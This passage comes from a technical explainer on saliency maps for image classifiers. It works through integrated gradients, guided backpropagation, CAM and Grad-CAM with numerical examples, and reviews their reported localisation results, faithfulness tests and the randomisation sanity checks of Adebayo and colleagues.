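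In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the change in $x$ is 2, so the score is their product, 1.

The scores of all the pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. The three-pixel network at (1, 0.5, 0.2) has a score of 2.4, and its score for an all-black image is 0:

| Pixel | Derivative × value | Fall in score when removed | Integrated gradients |
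|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| $x_3$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 5.4 | 5.8 | 2.4 |

The left-hand ReLU contributes 3 to the score, but only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both bright enough. Removing either pixel loses the whole 3, so the removal column counts the 3 twice. Integrated gradients gives each pixel 1.5, then subtracts 1 from $x_2$ for its part in the right-hand ReLU.

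Integrated gradients differs from gradient times input because of the constants in a network, such as the −1 in the left-hand ReLU. Without these constants, doubling every pixel would double the score, and the gradient would be the same all along the line from black to the image. Wang and colleagues note that for such networks, integrated gradients with a zero baseline is identical to gradient times input.

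In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. By completeness, the scores should add up to the change in output, so if they don't, the program needs more points.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is uniquely justified, because only its straight-line path treats interchangeable inputs equally. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four new sets of conditions that single out the method within a class of attribution methods. Choosing which conditions to require is still a matter of judgement. For example, when a function returns the smaller of two inputs,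 $\min(x_1, x_2)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit at (1, 3) to $x_1$, while a method from the economics of cost sharing gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

### What a baseline costs

A baseline is the input that an explanation compares the image with, and the choice of baseline can change the scores. In the example of $f$ at $x = 2$, a baseline of 0 gives the input a score of 1. A baseline of 1 gives it a score of 0, because the output doesn't change between 1 and 2. Both scores are correct, since each measures the change in output from a different baseline.

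Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition because it contains no objects and usually has a class score near zero. But the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so a black pixel then always gets a score of zero, as it does with gradient times input. Dark colour is a sign of melanoma, and *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) points out that a dark lesion would get almost no importance with a black baseline.

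A baseline of any other fixed colour likewise gives a score of zero to pixels of that colour. Random noise avoids this problem, but according to *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020), black images and uniform noise are both unlike anything in the network's training data. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) instead averages over many baselines drawn from a dataset. This method, called expected gradients, can highlight black pixels, but its scores depend on the choice of dataset. In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) argues that disagreement over baselines continues because there is no quantitative measure of what it means for an input to be missing.

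Integrated gradients can also pick up noise along the straight path from the baseline, because a few very large gradients can dominate the sum. *IDGI* (2023) describes one response, Guided Integrated Gradients, which instead follows a path that avoids the directions with the largest gradients.

### Three rules for going back through a ReLU

Changing backpropagation itself can also produce cleaner maps. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) treats methods that do this as a separate family from those that add noise. The best-known examples are older than SmoothGrad. In the deconvolutional network, Zeiler and Fergus set every negative value in the backward signal to zero. They reasoned that feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, so a reconstruction of them shouldn't be either.

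Their method also needs a record of which position held the largest value in each max-pooling window, so that it can put the signal back in the right place. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, had built a network without max-pooling, and for its higher layers the deconvolutional network produced no recognisable structure. They therefore combined its rule with that of the ordinary gradient and called the result guided backpropagation. If $y$ is the ReLU's input in the forward pass and $R$ is the signal arriving from the layer above, the rules are:

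| | Vanilla gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on $R$ if | $y > 0$ | $R > 0$ | $y > 0$ and $R > 0$ |
| $y = 2$, $R = 5$ | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| $y = 2$, $R = -5$ | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| $y = -2$, $R = 5$ | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| $y = -2$, $R = -5$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues wanted to remove the influence of neurons that lower the activation under study. Doing so produces much cleaner pictures but also removes real effects. In the three-pixel network at (1, 0.5, 0.2), the signal arriving at the right-hand ReLU is −2, so guided backpropagation blocks it and returns (3, 6, 0) instead of the gradient, (3, 4, 2). Brightening $x_3$ would raise the score, but the map gives it 0. In $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, both modified rules return 0 for every $x$, even between 0 and 1, where the true slope is 1.

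### Why the cleaner pictures resemble the photograph

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that guided backpropagation can produce a good picture of the input without using anything the network has learned. Their proof uses a network with one convolutional layer, one fully connected layer and entirely random weights.

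For each patch of the image, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that responded positively to the patch and have a positive weight for the chosen class. A filter that responds positively to a patch resembles it slightly and is otherwise random. Across many such filters, the random parts cancel and the resemblance remains, so the sum looks like the patch. The whole map therefore looks like the photograph, regardless of the chosen class. Convolution helps because its filters are small. For patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, on the order of a thousand filters is enough for a close match.

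The vanilla gradient also includes the filters with negative class weights, which cancel the resemblance and leave noise. The deconvolutional network leaves noise too, because it includes filters that didn't respond to the patch. Adding max-pooling changes this, because the largest value in a window nearly always comes from a positive response. Experiments on a photograph of a tabby cat, with 256 random filters, matched these predictions. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, and so did the deconvolutional network once max-pooling was added, while the vanilla gradient produced noise.

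The recovery is only partial in a trained network, because the convolutional layers filter out patches without edges or other learned patterns. This removes much of the background and makes the map look more like an explanation. The choice of class still had little effect on the map in the CNN VGG-16. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The vanilla gradient map changed a lot, while the other two hardly changed.

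This result is not enough to support their conclusion that the vanilla gradient highlights the pixels important to a class. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, vanilla gradient maps for two randomly chosen classes differed much more than guided backpropagation maps did, but the same was true in a VGG-16 with random weights, which has learned nothing about any class. A map that changes with the class may still be mostly noise. The case against guided backpropagation is stronger, because a map that stays the same across classes can't explain why the network chose one over another. Later tests with randomised networks supported this criticism, which also applies to Guided Grad-CAM because it multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

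### What the vanilla gradient keeps

The vanilla gradient takes one backward pass and has no baseline or noise level to choose, so everyone who differentiates the same score for the same image gets the same derivatives. Anyone can check them by changing a pixel slightly. At (1, 0.5, 0.2), raising $x_3$ by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, which matches the derivative of 2. SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.15$ gives about 1.84 for this pixel because it describes a neighbourhood of images. LIME also describes a neighbourhood, but uses only the model's outputs. Integrated gradients gives 0.4, the pixel's share of the change in score from a black image. Guided backpropagation gives 0, which Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge is not a true gradient.

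*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the vanilla gradient as as local as possible, and SmoothGrad as giving up a little precision for a clearer map. How far a pixel can change before the vanilla gradient mispredicts the score depends on the image. At (1, 0.5, 0.2), the derivative for $x_3$ predicts the score correctly until the pixel has brightened by 0.3, but at (1, 0.5, 0.49) it is wrong after 0.01.

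## From class activation mapping to Grad-CAM, 2015 to 2017

A vanilla gradient map depends on derivatives backpropagated through every layer of the network, and some of its noise probably comes from the many ReLUs they pass through. Class activation mapping (CAM) and Grad-CAM instead use the feature maps of a convolutional layer, usually the last one, which keeps the photograph's layout. Both methods multiply each feature map by a weight for the chosen class and add up the results. CAM uses weights that the network learned in training, while Grad-CAM uses averaged gradients.

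### CAM: swapping two sums

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced CAM for networks that end in a particular way. After the last convolutional layer comes global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by the mean of its values. A single layer then computes each class score as a weighted sum of those means:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k \right)$$

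Here $A_{ij}^k$ is the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ is the number of positions in a feature map, and $w_k^c$ is the weight of map $k$ for class $c$. The order of addition doesn't affect a total, so we can add over the feature maps first and over the positions afterwards:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \left( \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k \right)$$

The expression in brackets gives one number for each position. The grid of these numbers is the class activation map, and its mean equals the class score.

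For example, take a network whose last convolutional layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Their means are 1.5 and 1. If a class has weights of 1.6 and −0.8, its score is 1.6 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. If another class has weights of −0.4 and 1.2, its score is 0.6. The two class activation maps are

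$$\begin{pmatrix} 6.4 & -2.4 \\ -0.8 & 3.2 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} -1.6 & 3.6 \\ 1.2 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

with means of 1.6 and 0.6. The map for the first class peaks at the top left and the map for the second at the top right, although both use the same feature maps. Zhou and colleagues found the same behaviour in photographs. In a picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat lower part.

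CAM is exact for the layers it covers, because each cell's share of the class score is explicit. But it doesn't show which pixels produced a cell's value.

### Why CAM often needs retraining

Swapping the sums works only if the network computes the class score by averaging each feature map and taking a weighted sum of the averages. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers between its last feature maps and the class scores, with ReLUs between those layers, so no single weight connects a feature map to a class.

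Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced the fully connected layers in the networks they studied with a convolutional layer of 1,024 filters, global average pooling and one layer of class weights. They then trained the modified networks further on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The share of validation images for which the top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for their VGG network and from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet. It rose from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, an older and smaller network, but adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%.

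The loss of accuracy is tolerable in most of these cases. A bigger drawback is that the map explains the rebuilt network, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know why a network already in use gave a certain answer. Some networks, including the original GoogLeNet, already end in global average pooling and a single layer of weights, and CAM works on them without changes.

Taking the mean also affects what the network learns. When Zhou and colleagues trained a version of GoogLeNet that kept only the largest value of each feature map, it classified almost as well but located objects less accurately. They argued that with a mean, a filter's response to any part of an object raises the score, so training rewards responses across the whole object, whereas with a maximum only the strongest response counts.

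CAM had a lower error than vanilla gradients on the ImageNet localisation task. Zhou and colleagues reported a top-5 error on the test set of 37.1% with hand-tuned rules for choosing the bounding boxes, and 42.9% without them. Simonyan and colleagues had reported 46.4% with vanilla gradients.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for a special ending by calculating the weights from gradients. A longer journal version followed in 2019. The procedure is:

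1. Choose a convolutional layer and a class.
2. Run the image through the network and store the layer's feature maps, after their ReLU.
3. Run the backward pass from the class score, before the softmax, and stop at the chosen layer. This gives a derivative for every value in every feature map.
4. Average the derivatives over all positions of each feature map, which gives one weight per map.
5. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
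6. Apply a ReLU.
7. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolation.
8. Divide by the largest value, so that the map's peak is 1.

In symbols, the weight from step 4 is

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

and the map after step 6 is

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

Take the same two feature maps as before, but in a network with more complicated final layers. The backward pass might give these gradients:

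$$G^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 & 0 \\ -0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weight of the first feature map is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0) / 4 = 0.4, and the weight of the second is (−0.4 + 0 − 0.4 + 0) / 4 = −0.2. The weighted sum is

$$0.4 \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} - 0.2 \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 & -0.6 \\ -0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

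The ReLU replaces −0.6 and −0.2 with zero. Dividing by 1.6 then gives the finished map, before enlargement:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The feature maps come after a ReLU, so their values are never negative, and a cell can become negative only because of a feature map with a negative weight. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative cells because they want only the features that raise the class score, and they expect negative cells to belong to other classes. The discarded cells can also serve as an explanation. Reversing the sign of the gradients gives weights of −0.4 and 0.2 and, after the ReLU, a map with 0.6 at the top right and 0.2 at the bottom left. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation, because removing what is in those regions should make the network more confident in the class.

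The bottom-right cell scores half the maximum even though both of its own gradients are zero, because Grad-CAM averages gradients across cells. Later researchers criticised this side effect.

The weights can also be useful without a heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues used an existing method to name the filters in the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network by what they respond to, then listed those with the highest and lowest weights. For a photograph that the network classified as a bookstore, the highest included filters for books and shelves, and the lowest included filters for sky, road, water and cars. A filter may go unnamed if the method finds no good match for it, as happened with the door filters for a picture labelled "elevator door".

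### Why Grad-CAM reduces to CAM

On a network that ends in global average pooling and one layer of class weights, both methods apply. The class score is then the weighted sum of means from which CAM starts. Raising one value $A_{ij}^k$ by 1 raises the mean of its feature map by $1/Z$, and so raises the score by $w_k^c / Z$. This holds at every position:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

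Averaging $Z$ equal numbers leaves them unchanged, so $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c / Z$. The weighted sum in Grad-CAM is therefore

$$\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_k w_k^c A^k$$

which is the class activation map divided by $Z$. The constant disappears when we divide by the largest value. What remains is the ReLU, which CAM does not have.

In the CAM example, dividing the class weights of 1.6 and −0.8 by the four positions gives 0.4 and −0.2. These are the same weights as in the Grad-CAM example, so the finished maps are also the same. But every gradient for the first feature map is 0.4 in the CAM network, while the gradients in the Grad-CAM example range from 0 to 0.8. When the final layers do more than averaging and weighting, the Grad-CAM weights are only an approximation, which Selvaraju and colleagues call a partial linearisation. As with the vanilla gradient, the approximation is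 a linear function, but it replaces only the layers after the chosen one.

The journal version reports identical localisation errors for CAM and Grad-CAM on the original GoogLeNet, 60.09% for the first guess and 49.34% for five guesses. This match fits the proof but may not independently confirm it. Zhou and colleagues had already published the same two figures, using boxes drawn around cells above 20% of the maximum. Selvaraju and colleagues used a 15% threshold, so a new measurement would probably have differed slightly.

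### What enlarging and normalising hide

VGG-16 takes a 224 by 224 pixel image, and its last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 feature maps. A Grad-CAM map from this layer therefore contains 196 numbers, each corresponding to a square of 16 by 16 pixels. A vanilla gradient map contains 50,176 numbers.

Bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cells with weighted averages, turns this grid into a smooth heatmap. In the 2-by-2 example, the centre of the picture would get the average of all four cells, 0.375, though no cell has that value. The soft outline of a bright area in a Grad-CAM heatmap comes from this averaging, not from the shape of the object. Thin objects can disappear. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as starting points for training a network to outline objects, the network missed some bicycles. They thought the 14-by-14 grid might be the cause.

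The position of a bright area is also less certain than it looks. After thirteen convolutional layers and four rounds of pooling, one cell in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 can respond to a 196-by-196-pixel patch, which is most of the image. Placing the cell's value over its own 16-by-16-pixel square assumes that the cell responds mainly to the middle of this patch.

Normalisation removes the absolute scale of the values, as it does in vanilla gradient maps. If the weights in the example were 0.004 and −0.002 instead of 0.4 and −0.2, the finished map would be the same, even though the class score would be a hundred times less sensitive to the feature maps.

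Selvaraju and colleagues made invisible changes to a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 assigned it to "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog, and the one for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat. They count this as robustness to such changes. It helps someone who wants to find the dog, but it also means that a clear heatmap for a class is no evidence that the network gives that class more than a negligible probability. The maps for "airliner" and "space shuttle", the network's top two classes, seemed to highlight the background.

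The peak value of a map before normalisation can help show whether a class is in the picture. In another test, Selvaraju and colleagues made maps for a network's five most probable classes and rejected a class if its map's peak fell below a threshold. This wouldn't work with normalised maps, since they all peak at 1. A map passed if its peak fell on an object of the right class, or if its class was rejected and wasn't in the picture. Grad-CAM passed 70.58% of the time, against 60.30% for an earlier method called contrastive marginal winning probability (c-MWP).

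### Choosing the layer

Grad-CAM works at any convolutional layer, and an earlier layer would give a finer grid. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer as the best compromise. The fully connected layers after it no longer preserve the layout of the image, while the filters in earlier layers respond to small local patterns. The maps they made for "tiger cat" became steadily worse as they moved to earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet.

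Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image, which probably explains the decline. A filter that responds to edges will respond to both the cat and the dog, so no single weight can keep one animal and remove the other. A single weight is enough for a filter that responds to cats' faces, because the filter responds to the cat and not the dog.

In a ResNet with 200 layers, the maps changed little between most neighbouring layers but a lot wherever the network shrank its feature maps. Only the last group of layers located the cat and the dog correctly. Selvaraju and colleagues saw similar trends in ResNets with 18 and 50 layers.

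A finer grid seems to help if the filters are still specific enough. When Zhou and colleagues rebuilt GoogLeNet for CAM, they also removed some late layers, which enlarged its maps from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. The top-5 localisation error fell from 49.34% to 43.00%, even though the rebuilt network was worse at classification.

### Adding detail with Guided Grad-CAM

In a picture of a cat and a dog, a Grad-CAM map can show that the network's score for "tiger cat" depends on the area of the cat, but not whether it depends on the stripes or the ears. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map. For example, if guided backpropagation gives 0.6 to a pixel on a stripe and 0.1 to the fur beside it, and Grad-CAM gives 1 to this part of the image, the products are 0.6 and 0.1. If Grad-CAM gives 0 to the dog, every product there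 is 0. The result shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes in fine detail and leaves out the dog.

Choosing a different class changes the Grad-CAM factor but barely changes the guided backpropagation factor, because guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the photograph whatever the class. Stripes might therefore appear in a Guided Grad-CAM picture because they are prominent in the photograph, even if the network did not use them to recognise a tiger cat.

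### Changing one step at a time

Selvaraju and colleagues tested their design choices by changing one step of Grad-CAM at a time and measuring the localisation error of the network's first guess:

| Version | Top-1 localisation error |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 59.65% |
| Without the final ReLU | 74.98% |
| Absolute values of the gradients | 58.19% |
| Largest gradient instead of the average | 59.96% |
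| Guided backpropagation's rule at each ReLU | 59.14% |
| Deconvolutional network's rule at each ReLU | 83.95% |

Removing the final ReLU raises the error by 15.3 percentage points. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute this to negative cells, which indicate confusion between several classes in the picture, but the effect probably also depends on how the map is normalised. They drew each box around the largest connected region above 15% of the map's maximum. In the worked example, the cut-off is 15% of 1.6, or 0.24, which excludes the cells with −0.6 and −0.2 even without a ReLU. But if a program first rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, −0.2 becomes 0.4 / 2.2, or about 0.18. This is above the new cut-off of 0.15, so the box grows to include evidence against the class.

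Absolute gradients did slightly better than the standard method, but they count evidence against the class as evidence for it. In the example, they would change the second weight from −0.2 to 0.2, so the top-right cell would become 0.6 instead of −0.6. The 2017 version of the paper points out that most ImageNet photographs contain objects of only one class, so this mistake hardly affects the localisation score. Guided backpropagation's rule also lowered the error a little but made the maps less class-discriminative.

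The table gives little support for averaging the gradients over taking the largest one, because the errors differ by only 0.31 percentage points.

### Localisation compared with vanilla gradients and CAM

For the main comparison, Selvaraju and colleagues ran publicly available networks on the ImageNet validation set without retraining them. The vanilla gradient and CAM results below come from Zhou and colleagues. Each cell gives the localisation error for one guess and for five guesses, in per cent.

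| Network | Vanilla gradient | CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 61.12 / 51.46 | 57.20 / 45.14 | 56.51 / 46.41 |
| GoogLeNet | 61.31 / 50.55 | 60.09 / 49.34 | 60.09 / 49.34 |
| AlexNet | 65.17 / 52.64 | 67.19 / 52.16 | 68.3 / 56.6 |

On VGG-16, Grad-CAM clearly beat the vanilla gradient. It beat CAM by 0.69 percentage points with one guess but lost to it by 1.27 points with five.

Even Grad-CAM's small lead with one guess may not come from its maps. Classification errors also count in this task, and the VGG-16 rebuilt for CAM gave a wrong first answer for 33.40% of images, compared with 30.38% for the original. Among the images for which the first answer was right, the box was also right for about 64% with CAM and 62% with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's advantage in this comparison is that it keeps the original, more accurate network.

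The AlexNet row is less favourable to Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues didn't include the vanilla gradient for this network, but Zhou and colleagues had published vanilla gradient results for it that are better than Grad-CAM's for both one guess and five. The two papers' copies of AlexNet differed too little in accuracy to explain the gap. Colour segmentation also helped the vanilla gradient, whereas the Grad-CAM boxes came from a simple cut-off. These results therefore don't show that Grad-CAM locates objects better on every network.

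Grad-CAM maps also helped train other networks. An existing method trained a network to outline objects without hand-drawn outlines, using CAM maps as rough starting points instead. Replacing these with Grad-CAM maps from a standard VGG-16 raised the average overlap with the true outlines from 44.6% to 49.6% on the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs. In one failure, the outline covered two people's faces but not their clothes. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that the faces were the most distinctive part for the classifier. If so, the map could have been faithful to the classifier and still a poor guide to the outline.

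### Rank correlation with occlusion

To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each saliency map and an occlusion map of the same image. The average over 2,510 photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 validation set was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

Selvaraju et al. conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than earlier methods. The ranking of the methods supports this, but all the correlations are low. As a rough guide, if the two sets of values are jointly normal, a rank correlation of 0.254 means that Grad-CAM and occlusion would agree about 59% of the time on which of two random patches matters more. Guided backpropagation would agree with occlusion about 56% of the time, and guessing would agree 50% of the time.

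Some of the disagreement may come from how the maps are compared. The ReLU sets many cells of a Grad-CAM map to zero, which leaves them tied, while an occlusion map distinguishes patches that lower the score from patches that raise it. Occlusion maps also depend on patch size. Selvaraju and colleagues tried six sizes from 10 to 90 pixels on a side and preferred 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

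On a suitable network, CAM and Grad-CAM rank all the positive cells identically, so the gap between CAM's correlation of 0.208 and Grad-CAM's 0.254 must come from the rebuilt network or the ReLU, not from better weights. Selvaraju and colleagues do not report a correlation for the vanilla gradient.

Occlusion, or covering part of an image, remains a standard check on Grad-CAM. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of explanation methods for tissue images, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) describe gradient signals as correlational rather than causal. They say that showing a highlighted region influenced a prediction requires further evidence, for example that the prediction gets worse when a tumour region highlighted by Grad-CAM is covered.

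### Captions and answers to questions

The number that Grad-CAM differentiates doesn't have to be a class score. For a network that writes captions, Selvaraju and colleagues differentiated the logarithm of the caption's probability with respect to the last convolutional layer. In one photograph, the map highlighted the man and the pizza mentioned in the caption, but not a nearby woman the caption left out.

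The Grad-CAM paper also tested maps for captions that one network had generated for particular boxes in an image. It made the maps with a different network, which had been trained without any boxes. The average map value inside the right box was 3.27 times the average outside it for Grad-CAM, 2.32 times for guided backpropagation and 6.38 times for Guided Grad-CAM. A uniform map would have a ratio of 1. The results were weaker for single words. On 1,000 photographs, the peak of the map fell on the object that the word named only 30.0% of the time.

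For a network that answers questions about pictures, Grad-CAM had a rank correlation with occlusion of 0.60 and guided backpropagation had one of 0.42, both much higher than in the classification experiment. When the question was about the colour of a fire hydrant, the Grad-CAM map for "red" highlighted its red lower part and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap. Grad-CAM's correlation with maps of where people looked to answer the same kind of question was only 0.136, but comparing maps with people's attention measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

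### Two studies with people

The two human studies both tested Guided Grad-CAM, so neither shows how well people understand an ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap.

In the first experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues used photographs with objects of exactly two classes. They showed 43 online workers an explanation for one of the classes and asked which class it depicted. They tested four kinds of explanation on 90 combinations of image and class, and collected nine ratings for every picture. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Multiplying a deconvolutional network's map by Grad-CAM raised accuracy from 53.33% to 60.37%.

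According to the 2016 workshop version of the paper, workers chose between the two classes in the photograph, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Workers did worse than guessing when shown guided backpropagation, and only about 11 percentage points better than guessing when shown Guided Grad-CAM. The study is good evidence that the Grad-CAM factor makes guided backpropagation more class-discriminative, but workers shown Guided Grad-CAM still named the wrong class nearly 40% of the time.

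The second study tested whether explanations help people recognise the better of two networks. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 workers explanations from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16 for images that both networks had classified correctly. Workers rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

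Workers thus preferred the more accurate network even though they saw no difference between the two networks' answers. But most of this effect was already present with guided backpropagation alone, which shows little about why a network chose a particular class. The workers may have trusted whichever network had the clearer pictures. That would have led them to the right choice here, but to the wrong one if the less accurate network had produced the clearer pictures.

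### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to look for bias in a classifier. They trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each. The model did well on other images from the same search, but it correctly classified only 82% of a test set with equal proportions of men and women in both classes.

The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network had labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the pictures of doctors showed men and 93% of the pictures of nurses showed women. Selvaraju and colleagues added male nurses and female doctors to the training set while keeping the number of images per class the same. The retrained network classified 90% of the test set correctly, and in their examples its maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and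 short sleeves.

The heatmaps led to a hypothesis that could be tested without them. The improvement after rebalancing is good evidence that the skewed training set had hurt the classifier, but weaker evidence that the maps were faithful. Balancing the data would probably have helped no matter what the maps highlighted, and counting the errors by gender could have revealed the same problem.

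## Tests with randomised models and labels, 2018 to 2026

Nie and colleagues had shown that guided backpropagation can produce a recognisable image of a cat from a network with random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues built two tests for any saliency method on a similar idea. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method produces nearly the same map for it as for a trained network, the map can't explain what the trained network learned.

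### Random weights and shuffled labels

For the first test, Adebayo and colleagues made a map for a trained network, replaced some of its weights with random numbers, and made the map again for the same image. They did this in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they began with the layer that produces the class scores and worked down, randomising one more layer or block at each step until no trained weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet. In independent randomisation, they replaced the weights of one layer and left the others trained. This can show which layers a map depends on.

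For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8, and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised the labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. Both kinds of network have trained weights, but only those trained on the true labels have learned how images relate to their classes. If a method gave the same map for a CT scan whether the network was trained on correct or random diagnoses, the map couldn't explain what connects the scan to its correct diagnosis.

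### Measuring how much a map changes

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity. Two are Spearman rank correlations, one of the signed values and one of the absolute values. The third compares edges. It divides each map into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, records the directions of the edges in each square as a histogram, and correlates the histograms of the two maps. The fourth is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches at the same position in two maps $A$ and $B$:

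$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{c_1 + 2 m_A m_B}{c_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \cdot \frac{c_2 + 2 v_{AB}}{c_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of a patch, $v$ is its variance, $v_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares patterns. Identical patches score 1. As a check, Adebayo and colleagues compared random noise with vanilla gradient maps of 50 photographs, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

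Keeping or dropping the signs of the saliency values can reverse the result. Suppose four pixels have the values (0, 0, 1, 0.8), like part of a white digit on black. The trained network's gradient is (0.3, −0.7, 0.5, −0.2) and the random network's is (−0.4, 0.6, −0.6, 0.3). Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 0.5, −0.16) for the trained network and (0, 0, −0.6, 0.24) for the random one. Without signs, both maps rank the third pixel first, the fourth second and the background last, so their rank correlation is 1. With signs, it is −1. Over many random gradients, the signed correlation would average 0, but the unsigned one would stay high because the background pixels always rank last.

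### Which methods passed

Vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests, and the highlights in Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected after training on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that both methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same whichever layers were random. For example, the guided backpropagation map from a network trained to estimate children's bone age from X-rays was virtually indistinguishable from the map of a completely random network. Shuffling the labels changed the guided backpropagation maps of handwritten digits, but most of the digit still had positive values.

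Grad-CAM did badly on one of the measures, which summaries of these results usually leave out. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3 from the top down, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation had similar SSIM scores, the highest of all the methods. If SSIM had been the only measure, Grad-CAM would have failed along with the other two.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible in their maps after several blocks of the network had been given random weights. The maps also remained clearly similar to the originals by unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and edge histograms, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

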